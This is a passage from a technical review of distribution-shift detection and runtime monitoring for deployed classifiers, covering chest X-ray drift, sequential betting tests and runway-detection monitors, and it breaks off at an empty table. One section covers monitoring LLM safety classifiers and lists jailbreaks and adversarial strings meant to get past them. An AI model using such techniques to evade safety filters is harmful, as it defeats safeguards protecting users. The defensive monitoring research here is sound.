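*Failing Loudly* counts any alarm on altered data as a success. By that standard, MMD does better here than the classifier's probabilities, which reverses the earlier result, but it also raises many more alarms on harmless shifts. The probabilities still did better on the new study's CIFAR-10 test, where they detected 89% of the shifted windows and MMD detected 68%.

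The researchers' own method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the window while still classifying a set of labelled reference data correctly. This is easier when the window differs from the reference data, so a low error on the reference data triggers an alarm. For the results in the table, the researchers tuned CALD using known shifted data, which a deployed monitor would not have. They report similar average performance with a fixed setting.

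Two of the seven harmless shifts lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, so alarms on them would be correct in an application with a slightly stricter limit. The alarms on census data about income are harder to justify, because the model was 9.4 points more accurate after the shift. The tests on probabilities, on internal features and with MMD still raised an alarm for every window.

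## Chest X-rays: when a detected shift does and does not matter

The benchmarks above mostly used shifts that researchers had created or selected, but COVID-19 caused one that nobody had designed. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested shift detectors on chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before the pandemic and during its first year. They also measured how well a classifier read the same X-rays, so the study covers both whether the data changed and whether the classifier became worse.

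### The X-rays, the classifier and the detectors

The hospital group, Trillium Health Partners, has three sites in Mississauga, Ontario. The dataset contains 239,235 frontal chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. Kore and colleagues used the program CheXpert to extract labels for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from the radiologists' reports.

The classifier is a neural network that gives a probability for each of the 14 findings. Its developers had trained it on a public collection of X-rays, and Kore and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 scans from the first half of 2016. They compared three detectors:

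- The image detector uses an autoencoder to reduce each X-ray to 512 numbers.
- The output detector uses the classifier's 14 probabilities.
- The combined detector uses both.

All three use MMD with a permutation test to compare the window with the reference set, and raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

For the pandemic, the window was 500 X-rays sampled from a 30-day period. The reference set was another 500 from an earlier 30-day period, which ended 30 days before the window's period began. Both periods moved forward through time, whereas SafeML always compares new data with the training data. With a moving reference set, alarms eventually stop even if the change is permanent, because the reference period starts to include the new kind of data 60 days after the change and contains only such data after 90 days (own calculation).

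### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

The combined detector responded to the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 and to the end of the first wave, both times after a delay. The paper does not give the length of the delays. Its timeline shows only the combined detector, so readers cannot tell which of the three detectors responded first.

The long windows probably caused some of the delay. The dataset has about 4,000 X-rays per month, so the hospitals needed only about four days to take 500. Ten days into the pandemic, only a third of the images in a 30-day window come from the pandemic (own calculations). When fewer patients came in spring 2020, the researchers lengthened the windows until each had 500 images, which would delay detection further.

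Hazy patches in both lungs became common on the X-rays, and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. Radiologists could easily see both changes, but an MMD alarm does not show which of them caused it.

The classifier's AUROC, which Kore and colleagues averaged over the findings, stayed nearly constant throughout, so by this measure the pandemic was a real, detected shift with little loss of performance. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with a finding higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

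A stable AUROC doesn't prove that the classifier still works as well, though. AUROC depends on how the classifier ranks X-rays, not on how common a disease is. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 20% of X-rays show pneumonia, 67% of its flags are correct. If only 5% do, 30% are correct, but the AUROC is the same (own calculation). An AUROC averaged over several findings can also hide a drop in one of them. If the AUROC for one of 14 findings falls from 0.90 to 0.76, the average falls by only 0.01 (own calculation).

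The labels are another weak point, because they come from software that reads the reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect this software too. For example, doctors write more negatively about obese patients, so an increase in obese patients could make the labels less accurate. The classifier had no label for COVID-19. It only had to recognise findings such as lung opacity, and those labels can also be correct for a patient with COVID-19 (own reasoning).

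The same pandemic did disrupt another medical model. Guan and colleagues report that in April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-warning model after changes in the patient population had triggered spurious alerts. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the model and its task as well as the data.

### Changes in patient mix

Kore and colleagues also artificially shifted the patient mix. They replaced between 5% and 50% of a random sample with X-rays from one group, such as men or patients of one hospital, and compared the result with an ordinary sample. Each sample had 4,000 images. The table shows the smallest replacement that the combined detector detected for three groups. The figures in the last column were calculated for this report.

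| Group added | Usual share of patients | Smallest replacement detected | Group's share after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 10.7% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 69.9% |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 73.4% |

Inpatients were easier to detect than outpatients, even though outpatients make up only 19%. This does not fit the researchers' initial suspicion that rare groups are easier to detect, and they do not settle on a cause.

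A short derivation suggests that a group's rarity partly explains how few extra images from it the detector needs to detect a shift. If a group normally makes up a share π of the sample and researchers replace a share s of the sample with its images, the group's share rises by s · (1 − π), and the MMD (the square root of MMD²) grows in proportion to that rise. Replacing 5% of the sample with young patients raises their share by as much as replacing about 12% with patients over 65 raises theirs. The detector needed 30% for the older patients, so X-rays of young patients must also differ more from the rest than those of older patients do. Outpatients can be hard to detect despite being rare if their X-rays look like everyone else's (own derivation).

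Kore and colleagues point out that these differences may make the detector unfair. A hospital that relied on it would notice an influx of young patients much sooner than an influx of old ones.

The AUROC was again stable for most of these shifts. When the researchers changed the proportion of patients from each hospital, all the averaged performance measures moved by less than 3%. The F1 scores for single diseases were more likely to change. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of cases found).

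Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor guide to whether the data have changed. Their results also suggest that a detected change does not reliably mean performance has fallen.

They still see a use for alarms about harmless shifts, because a shift can make a hospital's own checks misleading. In their example, a hospital has 90% male patients and checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are false, which is 9% overall. If the patients become 90% women but the hospital keeps the same sampling plan, the check still gives 9%, while the true figure is about 19% (own calculations; the paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which do not follow from its counts). With a shift alarm, the hospital would know to change its sample.

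### How many X-rays a test needs

To test how sample size affects detection, the researchers replaced a growing share of the window with X-rays of men. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, the combined detector raised an alarm once that share reached 40%. With 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even at 50%.

Theory predicts this, because the smallest MMD that a test can detect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With an eighth of the images, a shift must be about 2.8 times as large to be detected, which would require replacing an impossible 113% of the window (own calculation). The pandemic comparison also used samples of 500, so COVID-19 must have changed the X-rays more than any of these changes in the proportion of men did.

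Trillium needs about a month to take 4,000 usable X-rays. A hospital with a tenth of its patients would need ten months (own calculation), which is far too slow to protect people from a sudden fault. Kore and colleagues leave each hospital to decide how to balance speed against sensitivity.

The images also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the dataset has about three X-rays per patient and images of the same person look alike. The test may therefore raise false alarms too often, as with consecutive video frames (own reasoning).

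### Alarms without harm, and harm without an alarm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a shift that could not affect a classifier's answers. They used two chest X-ray networks from the software library that Kore and colleagues used. Each network describes an image by 1,024 internal features, and its last layer calculates every output as a weighted sum of these. Some changes in the features therefore cancel out. If an output depends only on the sum of two features, for example, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second leaves it the same. The researchers changed the features only in ways that left every output the same.

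They then ran one MMD test on the compressed features and another on the outputs, with 200 images in each sample. They also tested images with 30 alterations, such as blur, noise and rotation. The table gives the number of alarms.

| Data | Cases | Feature test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed, outputs unchanged | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Altered images | 60 | 58 | 31 |
| Unaltered images | 60 | 3 | 3 |

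The feature test detected the change in all six constructed cases, even though the change could not have caused any wrong answers. Similarly, in a typical case with altered images, about 87% of the change in the features (measured by its squared size) had no effect on the five outputs studied.

The reverse can also happen. In another experiment, with two other networks, Badea and colleagues added a constant to each output before converting it to a probability. Adding 1 turns a probability of 10% into 23%, before any later calibration (own calculation). The two larger additions worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0). The output test detected all of the additions, and the feature test detected none.

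The feature test missed this loss, but the loss is artificial, and the researchers chose the smallest change in the features that would produce it. With the original two networks, the feature test detected most such changes. Their effect on the Brier score was also small, at most 0.00135 compared with a normal score of 0.056.

The researchers also found that the change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of how much the Brier score would worsen under an unfamiliar alteration. Its typical error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing the average loss every time. The feature signals were no better than guessing. For a fall in AUROC, the feature test gave the best predictions, and the average probability was worse than guessing. Engineers therefore have to decide what kind of loss matters before they choose a monitor.

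The experiments with altered images do not show how these signals behave in a hospital, because the alterations are artificial and both original networks fell short of the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern in tumour classification. Input tests detected changes that did not always reduce performance, while an indicator based on the model's confidence followed performance closely.

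### Estimating harm without labels

The 2025 review by Guan and colleagues calls for monitors that distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and for updates only when performance has dropped significantly. It notes that most research covers only detection. The review contains no original experiments but describes several ways to estimate performance without new labels.

One of them, Average Thresholded Confidence, estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Engineers use labelled data to choose a confidence level so that the share of images above it matches the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is right on 90% of images, they choose the level that 90% of images exceed. If only 80% of later images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The estimate fails when the classifier becomes confidently wrong (own example).

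Other methods look for disagreement between models that fit the known data about equally well. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one, D3M, and proves that it detects deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data change. Nguyen and colleagues also use disagreement in their method, CALD. They tested its limits on artificial data by moving the inputs along the boundary between two classes, which is a harmless shift. CALD raised no alarms for small movements but did for larger ones. They consider some such false alarms unavoidable for a monitor that uses a model's features but no labels.

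### Counterfactual model testing

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes recreating a shift in old data with known labels. It distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that records it, because the two can look identical in the data. In the main example, a music service predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers have lost interest, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database error has replaced their activity with zeros, which has no effect on whether they cancel.

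The method has five steps:

1. Engineers use system records to find which parts of the data pipeline have changed, such as a table that no longer links to some customers.
2. They reproduce these faults in the labelled reference set.
3. They give each reference case a weight so that the features unaffected by the faults have the same distribution as in the current data.
4. They run the model on the result and score it against the known labels. This estimates its current performance.
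5. They repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference between the two scores estimates the benefit of that repair.

Suppose a model is right for 90% of old customers and 70% of new ones. If the share of new customers rises from 50% to 80%, the weights in step 3 lower the estimated accuracy from 80% to 74% (own calculation, with invented figures).

To show why the cause of a shift matters, Leest and colleagues first estimated the model's F1 score with two existing methods: reweighting, which treats every shift as a population change, and optimal transport, which treats every shift as a recording fault. The table gives the average error of each method.

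| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption is right, but otherwise does worse than no correction. When both changes occurred together, making no correction would have been better.

They then tested the full method on 15 tabular datasets with real population differences and simulated faults. It usually gave the most accurate estimates. For customer cancellations with missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

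In a twelve-week simulation, the size of a fault was a poor predictor of its harm. In week 6, a substantial share of customers had missing profiles, but restoring them would have helped little, and a changed payment code mattered more. In week 12, repairing out-of-date listening data would even have lowered the F1 score.

The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled almost doubled. The drop occurred in the original data, without any of the simulated faults, and the researchers do not know why. Reweighting assumes that customers with the same unaffected features still behave as before, so it would miss a change in that behaviour. The true labels took 37 days to arrive.

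The main experiments also assume that engineers have correctly identified every fault, which is optimistic for a real system. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on medical images. A hospital could plausibly use it for a new scanner setting by applying the same change to old, labelled X-rays. It would not have helped much with COVID-19, because X-rays from 2019 include no patients with the disease, and reweighting those X-rays cannot add any (own reasoning). The hospital would have needed radiologists to label some of the new X-rays to find out how the classifier performed on COVID-19 patients.

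## Testing continuously while limiting false alarms

With the four-second windows of the CARLA experiment, a test at the 5% significance level runs 900 times an hour and raises about 45 false alarms when the data distribution has not changed. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a minute is 54% (own calculations).

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated data to demonstrate the problem. They drew sequences of zeros and ones with a true average of 0.6 and calculated a lower limit for the average, which should exceed the true value at most 10% of the time. The usual formula met this standard when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated the limit as the data came in, it had soon been too high at least once in more than 10%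 of the sequences.

Engineers could apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of windows. For a one-hour drive, each test would get a false-alarm limit of 0.05/900, which raises the critical KS distance from 0.124 to 0.21 for 120 independent values and a very large reference set. A monitor with no fixed end needs limits that shrink as it runs, so that their sum never exceeds 5%. In one series that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the limit for test number i is proportional to 1/i². The critical distance is then 0.27 after an hour and 0.36 after 1,000 hours (own calculations), so the monitor becomes less sensitive the longer it runs. It also tests each window separately, so it cannot combine weak evidence from many windows.

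### Testing by betting

A better method treats the test as a series of bets. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939, according to Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*. It works as follows:

1. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each observation, it places a bet against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. The bet assigns a multiplier to every possible outcome. No multiplier may be negative, and their expected value must be at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.
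3. The observation arrives, and the monitor multiplies its wealth by the matching number.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the monitor raises an alarm. Otherwise it places the next bet.

With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing is wrong,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The chance of any false alarm is at most 5% for as long as the monitor runs, however often it checks. To see why, suppose a gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. The game is fair at best, so no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, the expected wealth would be more than 20 · 0.05 = 1, which is impossible.

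Suppose a classifier may be wrong on at most 10% of images. Let z be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let ε = 0.1 be the permitted error rate. The monitor can multiply its wealth each time by

1 + λ · (z − ε)

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 · 2.8 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. Here is a run of eight images (own calculations).

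| Image | Answer | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 2.80 |
| 2 | Right | 2.24 |
| 3 | Right | 1.79 |
| 4 | Wrong | 5.02 |
| 5 | Right | 4.01 |
| 6 | Wrong | 11.24 |
| 7 | Right | 8.99 |
| 8 | Wrong | 25.18, alarm |

The guarantee holds for any bet λ from 0 up to 1/ε, but a badly chosen λ can delay the alarm or prevent it. A bet of λ = 2 is best if the true error rate is 28%. With λ = 5, the wealth tends to shrink even at an error rate of 20%, which is twice the limit (own calculations). Practical methods therefore adjust the bet over time. They may base each bet on all earlier observations, but not on the outcome being bet on.

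### Testing for harm instead of change

Engineers choose the monitor's null hypothesis. If it is that the new inputs have the same distribution as the reference set, any shift can set off an alarm, including one that hardly affects the model's performance. The arrival of COVID-19, for example, changed the X-rays but hardly changed the classifier's AUROC. If the null hypothesis is instead that the model's risk (its expected loss, such as the probability of a wrong answer) is within the limit, such shifts should not set off an alarm.

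Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced sequential tests for harmful shifts in this sense. Their hypothesis is that the risk in operation exceeds the risk on the original data by no more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. An alarm is false if this hypothesis is true. The method has three steps:

1. Engineers test the model on labelled data from the original distribution and calculate an upper limit for its risk there.
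2. In operation, the monitor updates a lower limit for the current risk with each new labelled example. Techniques related to betting make this limit valid at all times simultaneously.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If engineers accept a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, they can allow each limit a 2.5% chance of being wrong. In one of the simulations, 1,000 labelled examples put the upper limit about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. With a tolerance of five points, a model with a measured error rate of 10% would therefore trigger an alarm only once the lower limit passed 17.5% (own calculation), so a lasting rise to 17% might never trigger one.

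Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits with several kinds of corruption, using a tolerance of ten points. Only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered an alarm, although this is arguably the least harmful corruption for a human reader. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to small colour photographs. The model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was 1 if the set omitted the correct label. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. With enough images, a good shift test could also detect the lighter fog, but by this definition that would be a false alarm.

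When the distribution keeps changing, the method tests the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a late failure. Suppose the limit is 10% and the classifier has an error rate of 5% on the first 10,000 images and 20% after that. The average then takes another 5,000 images to reach 10% (own calculation), and allowing for chance would delay the alarm further.

### Monitoring the current risk

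Timans and colleagues instead test whether the risk has exceeded the limit at any single time. Their monitor uses the multiplier from the example above and chooses the bet from the average loss so far, μ, and its variance, σ²:

λ = (μ − ε) / (σ² + (μ − ε)²)

They set λ to zero if this is negative and cap it at 1/(2ε), so the monitor bets nothing while the average loss is below the limit and bets more when losses are high and consistent. With ε = 0.1 and an observed error rate of 30%, λ is 0.8 (own calculation).

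They ran three main experiments, each with a risk limit of 10% and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%:

- A classifier trained on small colour photographs received a growing share of house numbers, and the system had to flag these as outliers. The loss counted both missed outliers and wrongly flagged photographs.
- A classifier of land use in satellite images, trained on 2002–2012, received images from 2013–2017. It gave a set of labels, and the loss was 1 if the correct one was missing.
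- A model trained on a healthy ship's engine had to predict a range for the engine's wear as the compressor aged. The loss was 1 if the true value was outside the range.

They monitored many settings of each system, such as different cut-offs for calling an image an outlier. For comparison, they used a simple monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the average loss in a recent window passes 10%, with no allowance for chance. The delays below are the average number of observations between the true risk passing the limit and the alarm.

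| Experiment | Window | Simple average: delay | Settings with over 10% false alarms | Betting: delay | Settings with over 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| Satellite images | 365 | 137 | 3% | 239 | 0% |
| Ship's engine | 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 | 0% |

The simple average reacted sooner but often broke the false-alarm limit. In the outlier experiment, two other methods with false-alarm guarantees took 444 and 833 observations, longer than the betting monitor. The betting monitor produced no false alarms in 50 trials per setting, although the limit allowed 10%. It was more conservative than the limit required, which caused part of its delay.

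The satellite experiment simulated one image a day, so a delay of 239 observations is about eight months. Larger batches shortened the delay. With ten labelled images per step instead of one, the delay in the outlier experiment fell from 349 steps to 176, but the monitor used 1,760 labels instead of 349 (own calculation).

### Why these tests are hard to use in a car

Both methods need correct labels for the inputs they test. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to cover only some inputs and to arrive late or in batches. Timans and colleagues assume that the label becomes known after each decision. A streaming service that predicts cancellations eventually gets such labels, but a car that classifies road signs does not.

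Even with instant labels, the tests would be slow, because a car that passes a sign every ten seconds takes 58 minutes to collect 349 labels (own calculation). A manufacturer could instead collect a random sample of images from all its cars and have people label them each day. This could show that the fleet has begun to misread signs after a software update, but it would not warn a driver who is entering fog. The sample has to be random because if drivers send in only the mistakes they notice, the measured error rate will be far too high (own reasoning).

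A stored map could supply some labels, since it lists the speed limits on many roads. But the map may be out of date, so when it differs from the classifier's output, either could be wrong.

Consecutive images cause another problem. Timans and colleagues test the hypothesis that the expected loss stays within the limit at every step, given everything observed so far. If a camera takes 30 pictures of one faded sign and the classifier misreads the first ten, it will probably misread the eleventh too. The hypothesis is then false, and the monitor may raise an alarm even if the classifier gets 99% of signs right overall. Engineers who care about the overall rate should count each sign once (own reasoning).

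Researchers are currently working on label-free versions. According to Timans and colleagues, Amoukou and colleagues adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach to unlabelled data in 2024. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same approach as a benchmark for its own method, which aims to detect shifts sooner while keeping the false-alarm guarantee.

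### Fewer false alarms mean longer delays

A higher alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer, but the wealth takes longer to reach it. The delay also depends on how far the risk is above the limit. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

Timans and colleagues prove that in the worst case the detection delay grows with the time before the shift. In the example with λ = 2, a classifier that gets 20 images right in a row reduces the monitor's wealth from 1 to 0.01, and this wealth has to recover before the monitor can raise an alarm (own calculation). Their adaptive bets avoid most of this drop in wealth, but a long history of good results can still delay detection by keeping the model's average loss low. In the engine experiment, the delay was 1,416 observations when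 the monitor used the full history and 394 when it used only the last 50 observations.

Another solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, but false alarms are on average at least 1/α steps apart, as Podkopaev and Ramdas explain. This guarantee is weak at α = 0.05, because with four-second steps, false alarms could be 80 seconds apart on average. The table shows the drawback of a stronger guarantee for a risk limit of 10% (own calculations, assuming independent images and the best bet for each error rate).

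| Wealth at which the alarm sounds | Average gap between false alarms, at least | Delay at 30% errors | Delay at 20% errors | Delay at 12% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 images | 20 images | 70 images | 1,400 images |
| 1,000 | 1,000 images | 45 images | 160 images | 3,300 images |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 images | 90 images | 310 images | 6,600 images |

The time between false alarms grows in proportion to the threshold, while the detection delay grows only with the threshold's logarithm. Making false alarms 50,000 times rarer therefore multiplies the delay by less than five. Small excesses over the limit take much longer to detect than large ones. The delay is about 70 times as long at a 12% error rate as at 30%.

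### A monitor for language-model safety filters

When labels are unavailable, engineers can still limit false alarms over a longer period by using simulations to choose the threshold. Jun Wen Leong did this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026). Leong tested four classifiers that estimate the probability that a user's request to a language model is unsafe: DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

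The monitor computes the KS distance between its window of 100 or 200 scores and the fixed reference set. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless requests, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these 50 maxima. This limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole stream of up to 500 requests, rather than in each window, and accounts for the overlap between successive windows. The limit is approximate because the 97th percentile of 50 values depends on the two or three largest.

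Each test stream had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 of a different kind. Leong used five kinds:

- paraphrases of harmful requests
- harmful requests in Singlish, which mixes English with other languages
- harmful requests inside long, harmless texts
- "jailbreaks" from public collections, which are requests written to get around a model's restrictions
- harmful requests with a string of characters added to mislead a classifier

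With 20 random repetitions and both window sizes, this came to 800 runs. The table gives the average number of requests between the shift and the alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long text | Jailbreak | Misleading string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

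The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but Leong counted 694 as valid detections. In the other 106, it had raised an alarm before the shift or on a matching stream that had no shift. Among streams of 500 harmless requests, the share with a false alarm was 2% for Text-Moderation, 3% for Llama Guard 3, 8% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with a million requests a day handles 2,000 such streams, so it would get between 40 and 190 false alarms a day (own calculation). The true rates may be higher, because Leong used some of the same requests to set the thresholds and to measure false alarms.

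The shortest delays are close to the minimum for this method. In one experiment, the threshold for DeBERTa with a window of 100 was 0.292. Each new score can raise the distance by at most 0.01, so an alarm takes about 29 shifted requests, or fewer if the distance was already above zero by chance (own calculation). The larger window took an average of 46 requests to raise an alarm, compared with 40 for the smaller one, but had slightly fewer false alarms.

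Leong stresses that these alarms show that the scores changed, not that accuracy fell. The reference requests were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have triggered an alarm. The long-text results are also limited because the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which often removed the harmful passage.

An alarm threshold set on uniform data is unreliable in ordinary use, where traffic is more varied. When Leong tested DeBERTa on harmless requests from five sources, including chat, computer code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%.

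A window of 100 also misses changes that affect only a small share of requests. In a simulation where a constant share of scores was shifted, that share had to reach 20% before the KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, though it took 931 requests. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 requests, while KS took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the changes. But the scores were artificial and every monitor started exactly when the shift began, which made the task easier. On varied harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms in nearly every stream in one run and in only 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

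The study also included a betting test on the average score. In a smaller experiment, it detected all 120 shifts and raised no false alarms on 40 unshifted streams, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8.8%. Ville's inequality applies only if the test uses the true average of the unshifted scores, but Leong had to estimate it from 500 scores. In simulations, estimating the average raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to between 1.0% and 4.5%. When both tests used the same reference scores, the betting test needed an average of 36 requests to detect a shift, while the KS monitor needed 28. The betting test was no faster at detecting gradual changes either.

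### Sequential tests for ECDF distances

Engineers can turn the KS distance into a bet. The monitor uses past data to estimate c, the value at which the gap between the two ECDFs is largest, then bets that the next operational input will be at most c and that a random reference input will not. Shekhar and Ramdas describe this approach for a general class of distances, using the term "witness function" for the function that best separates the two distributions. They also built a working test for MMD that needs no labels or permutations.

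For example, suppose 30% of reference images have a brightness below 80, and at dusk 60% of new images do. For each pair of one new and one reference image, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.5 if only the new image is below 80, by 0.5 if only the reference image is, and by 1 otherwise. If nothing has changed, the first two cases are equally likely, so the wealth stays the same on average. At dusk, the first case has a probability of 42% and the second 12%, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 34 pairs (own calculation).

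Others have tested the KS distance itself sequentially. Howard and Ramdas give a test in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) that raises an alarm when, after t values from each distribution,

KS > 2A · √((log log(et/m) + C) / t)

Here A and m are constants that the user chooses, and C depends on them and on α. The double logarithm accounts for continuous checking. It grows slowly, from 2.1 at 1,000 values to 2.7 at a million when m = 1 (own calculation). The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, and the test eventually detects any lasting difference between the two distributions.

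This test covers one feature and assumes independent values, so it does not solve the problems of testing many features or correlated video frames. It also uses all the data since the start, so a long normal period makes a later shift harder to detect.

Leong also tried a "scan martingale", which is closer to a run-time monitor. It uses the reference ECDF to calculate a p-value for how extreme each new score is, and multiplies its wealth by 0.3 · p^(−0.7). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 7.5, and one of 0.5 roughly halves it (own calculations). The monitor starts a new bet with every request and keeps the latest 50 running. It raised false alarms in at most 1% of unshifted streams for all four classifiers, without a separate threshold for each. However, its theoretical guarantee covers only 50 requests and depends on a step that Leong did not prove. It was also less sensitive than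 the KS monitor to some gradual changes. In a simulation where a new kind of request came to make up 20% of those sent to Llama Guard 3, it detected 13% of the shifts, while the KS monitor detected 97%.

The SafeML studies described above all test each window separately, and nobody seems to have combined SafeML with a sequential test. The combination would limit alarms over a whole drive in which the data have not changed, but it would not limit alarms about harmless shifts.

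## Aircraft landing: judging each image as it arrives

An aircraft on final approach has little time to collect a window of images. At 140 knots, it covers the last three nautical miles in 77 seconds (own calculation). If the camera lens ices over, the system needs to detect this within a frame or two, which is a good reason to judge each image separately. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study from April 2026, tests three monitors that do this.

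### The runway detector

A vision-based landing system works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the camera image. The study covers the first step, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway. The researchers trained YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, on 6,410 synthetic Google Earth Studio images from LARD, a dataset of landing images. They tested it on 2,212 more, which show 79 runways that were not in the training data.

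The detector counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway. A predicted box matched if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two cover together, a stricter limit than the usual 50%. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, so it is far from ready to land an aircraft.

### Three monitors

Each monitor checks something different:

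- The flight-condition monitor checks whether the aircraft is in a situation the system was designed for (its "operational design domain"). It takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects the image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles away or banked by more than 10 degrees.
- The image-property monitor looks for out-of-distribution inputs. It calculates the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges of each image, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data.
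- The network-feature monitor looks for signs that the detector is wrong, or "out of model scope". It stores the range of values in the network's last layer for groups of correct training detections, and rejects a detection whose values lie outside all of these ranges.

The researchers measured errors caught, errors missed, and correct results rejected, each as a share of all images. The last two columns of the table were calculated for this report.

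| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Caught, as share of errors | Rejected, as share of correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flight condition | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image property | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Network feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

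A monitor that rejected a random fifth of the images would catch about 20% of the errors and reject 20% of the correct results. The flight-condition and image-property monitors hardly did better than that. Only the network-feature monitor was clearly better than chance.

With all three monitors, the system rejected 41% of the images, but the error rate fell only from 20.2% among all images to 17.7% among those it accepted (own calculations). The researchers stress that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. However, three unrelated monitors with the same catch rates would together catch 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% measured (own calculation). The monitors therefore do not simply duplicate each other, but the result is weak evidence that each finds its own kind of error. The researchers acknowledge that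 the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

### Fog, noise and blur

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The flight-condition monitor cannot detect such changes because they don't change the aircraft's position. The table shows some of the results as shares of all images. The "images rejected" column is the sum of the errors caught and the correct results rejected.

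| Alteration | Detector wrong | Image property: errors missed | Image property: images rejected | Network feature: errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
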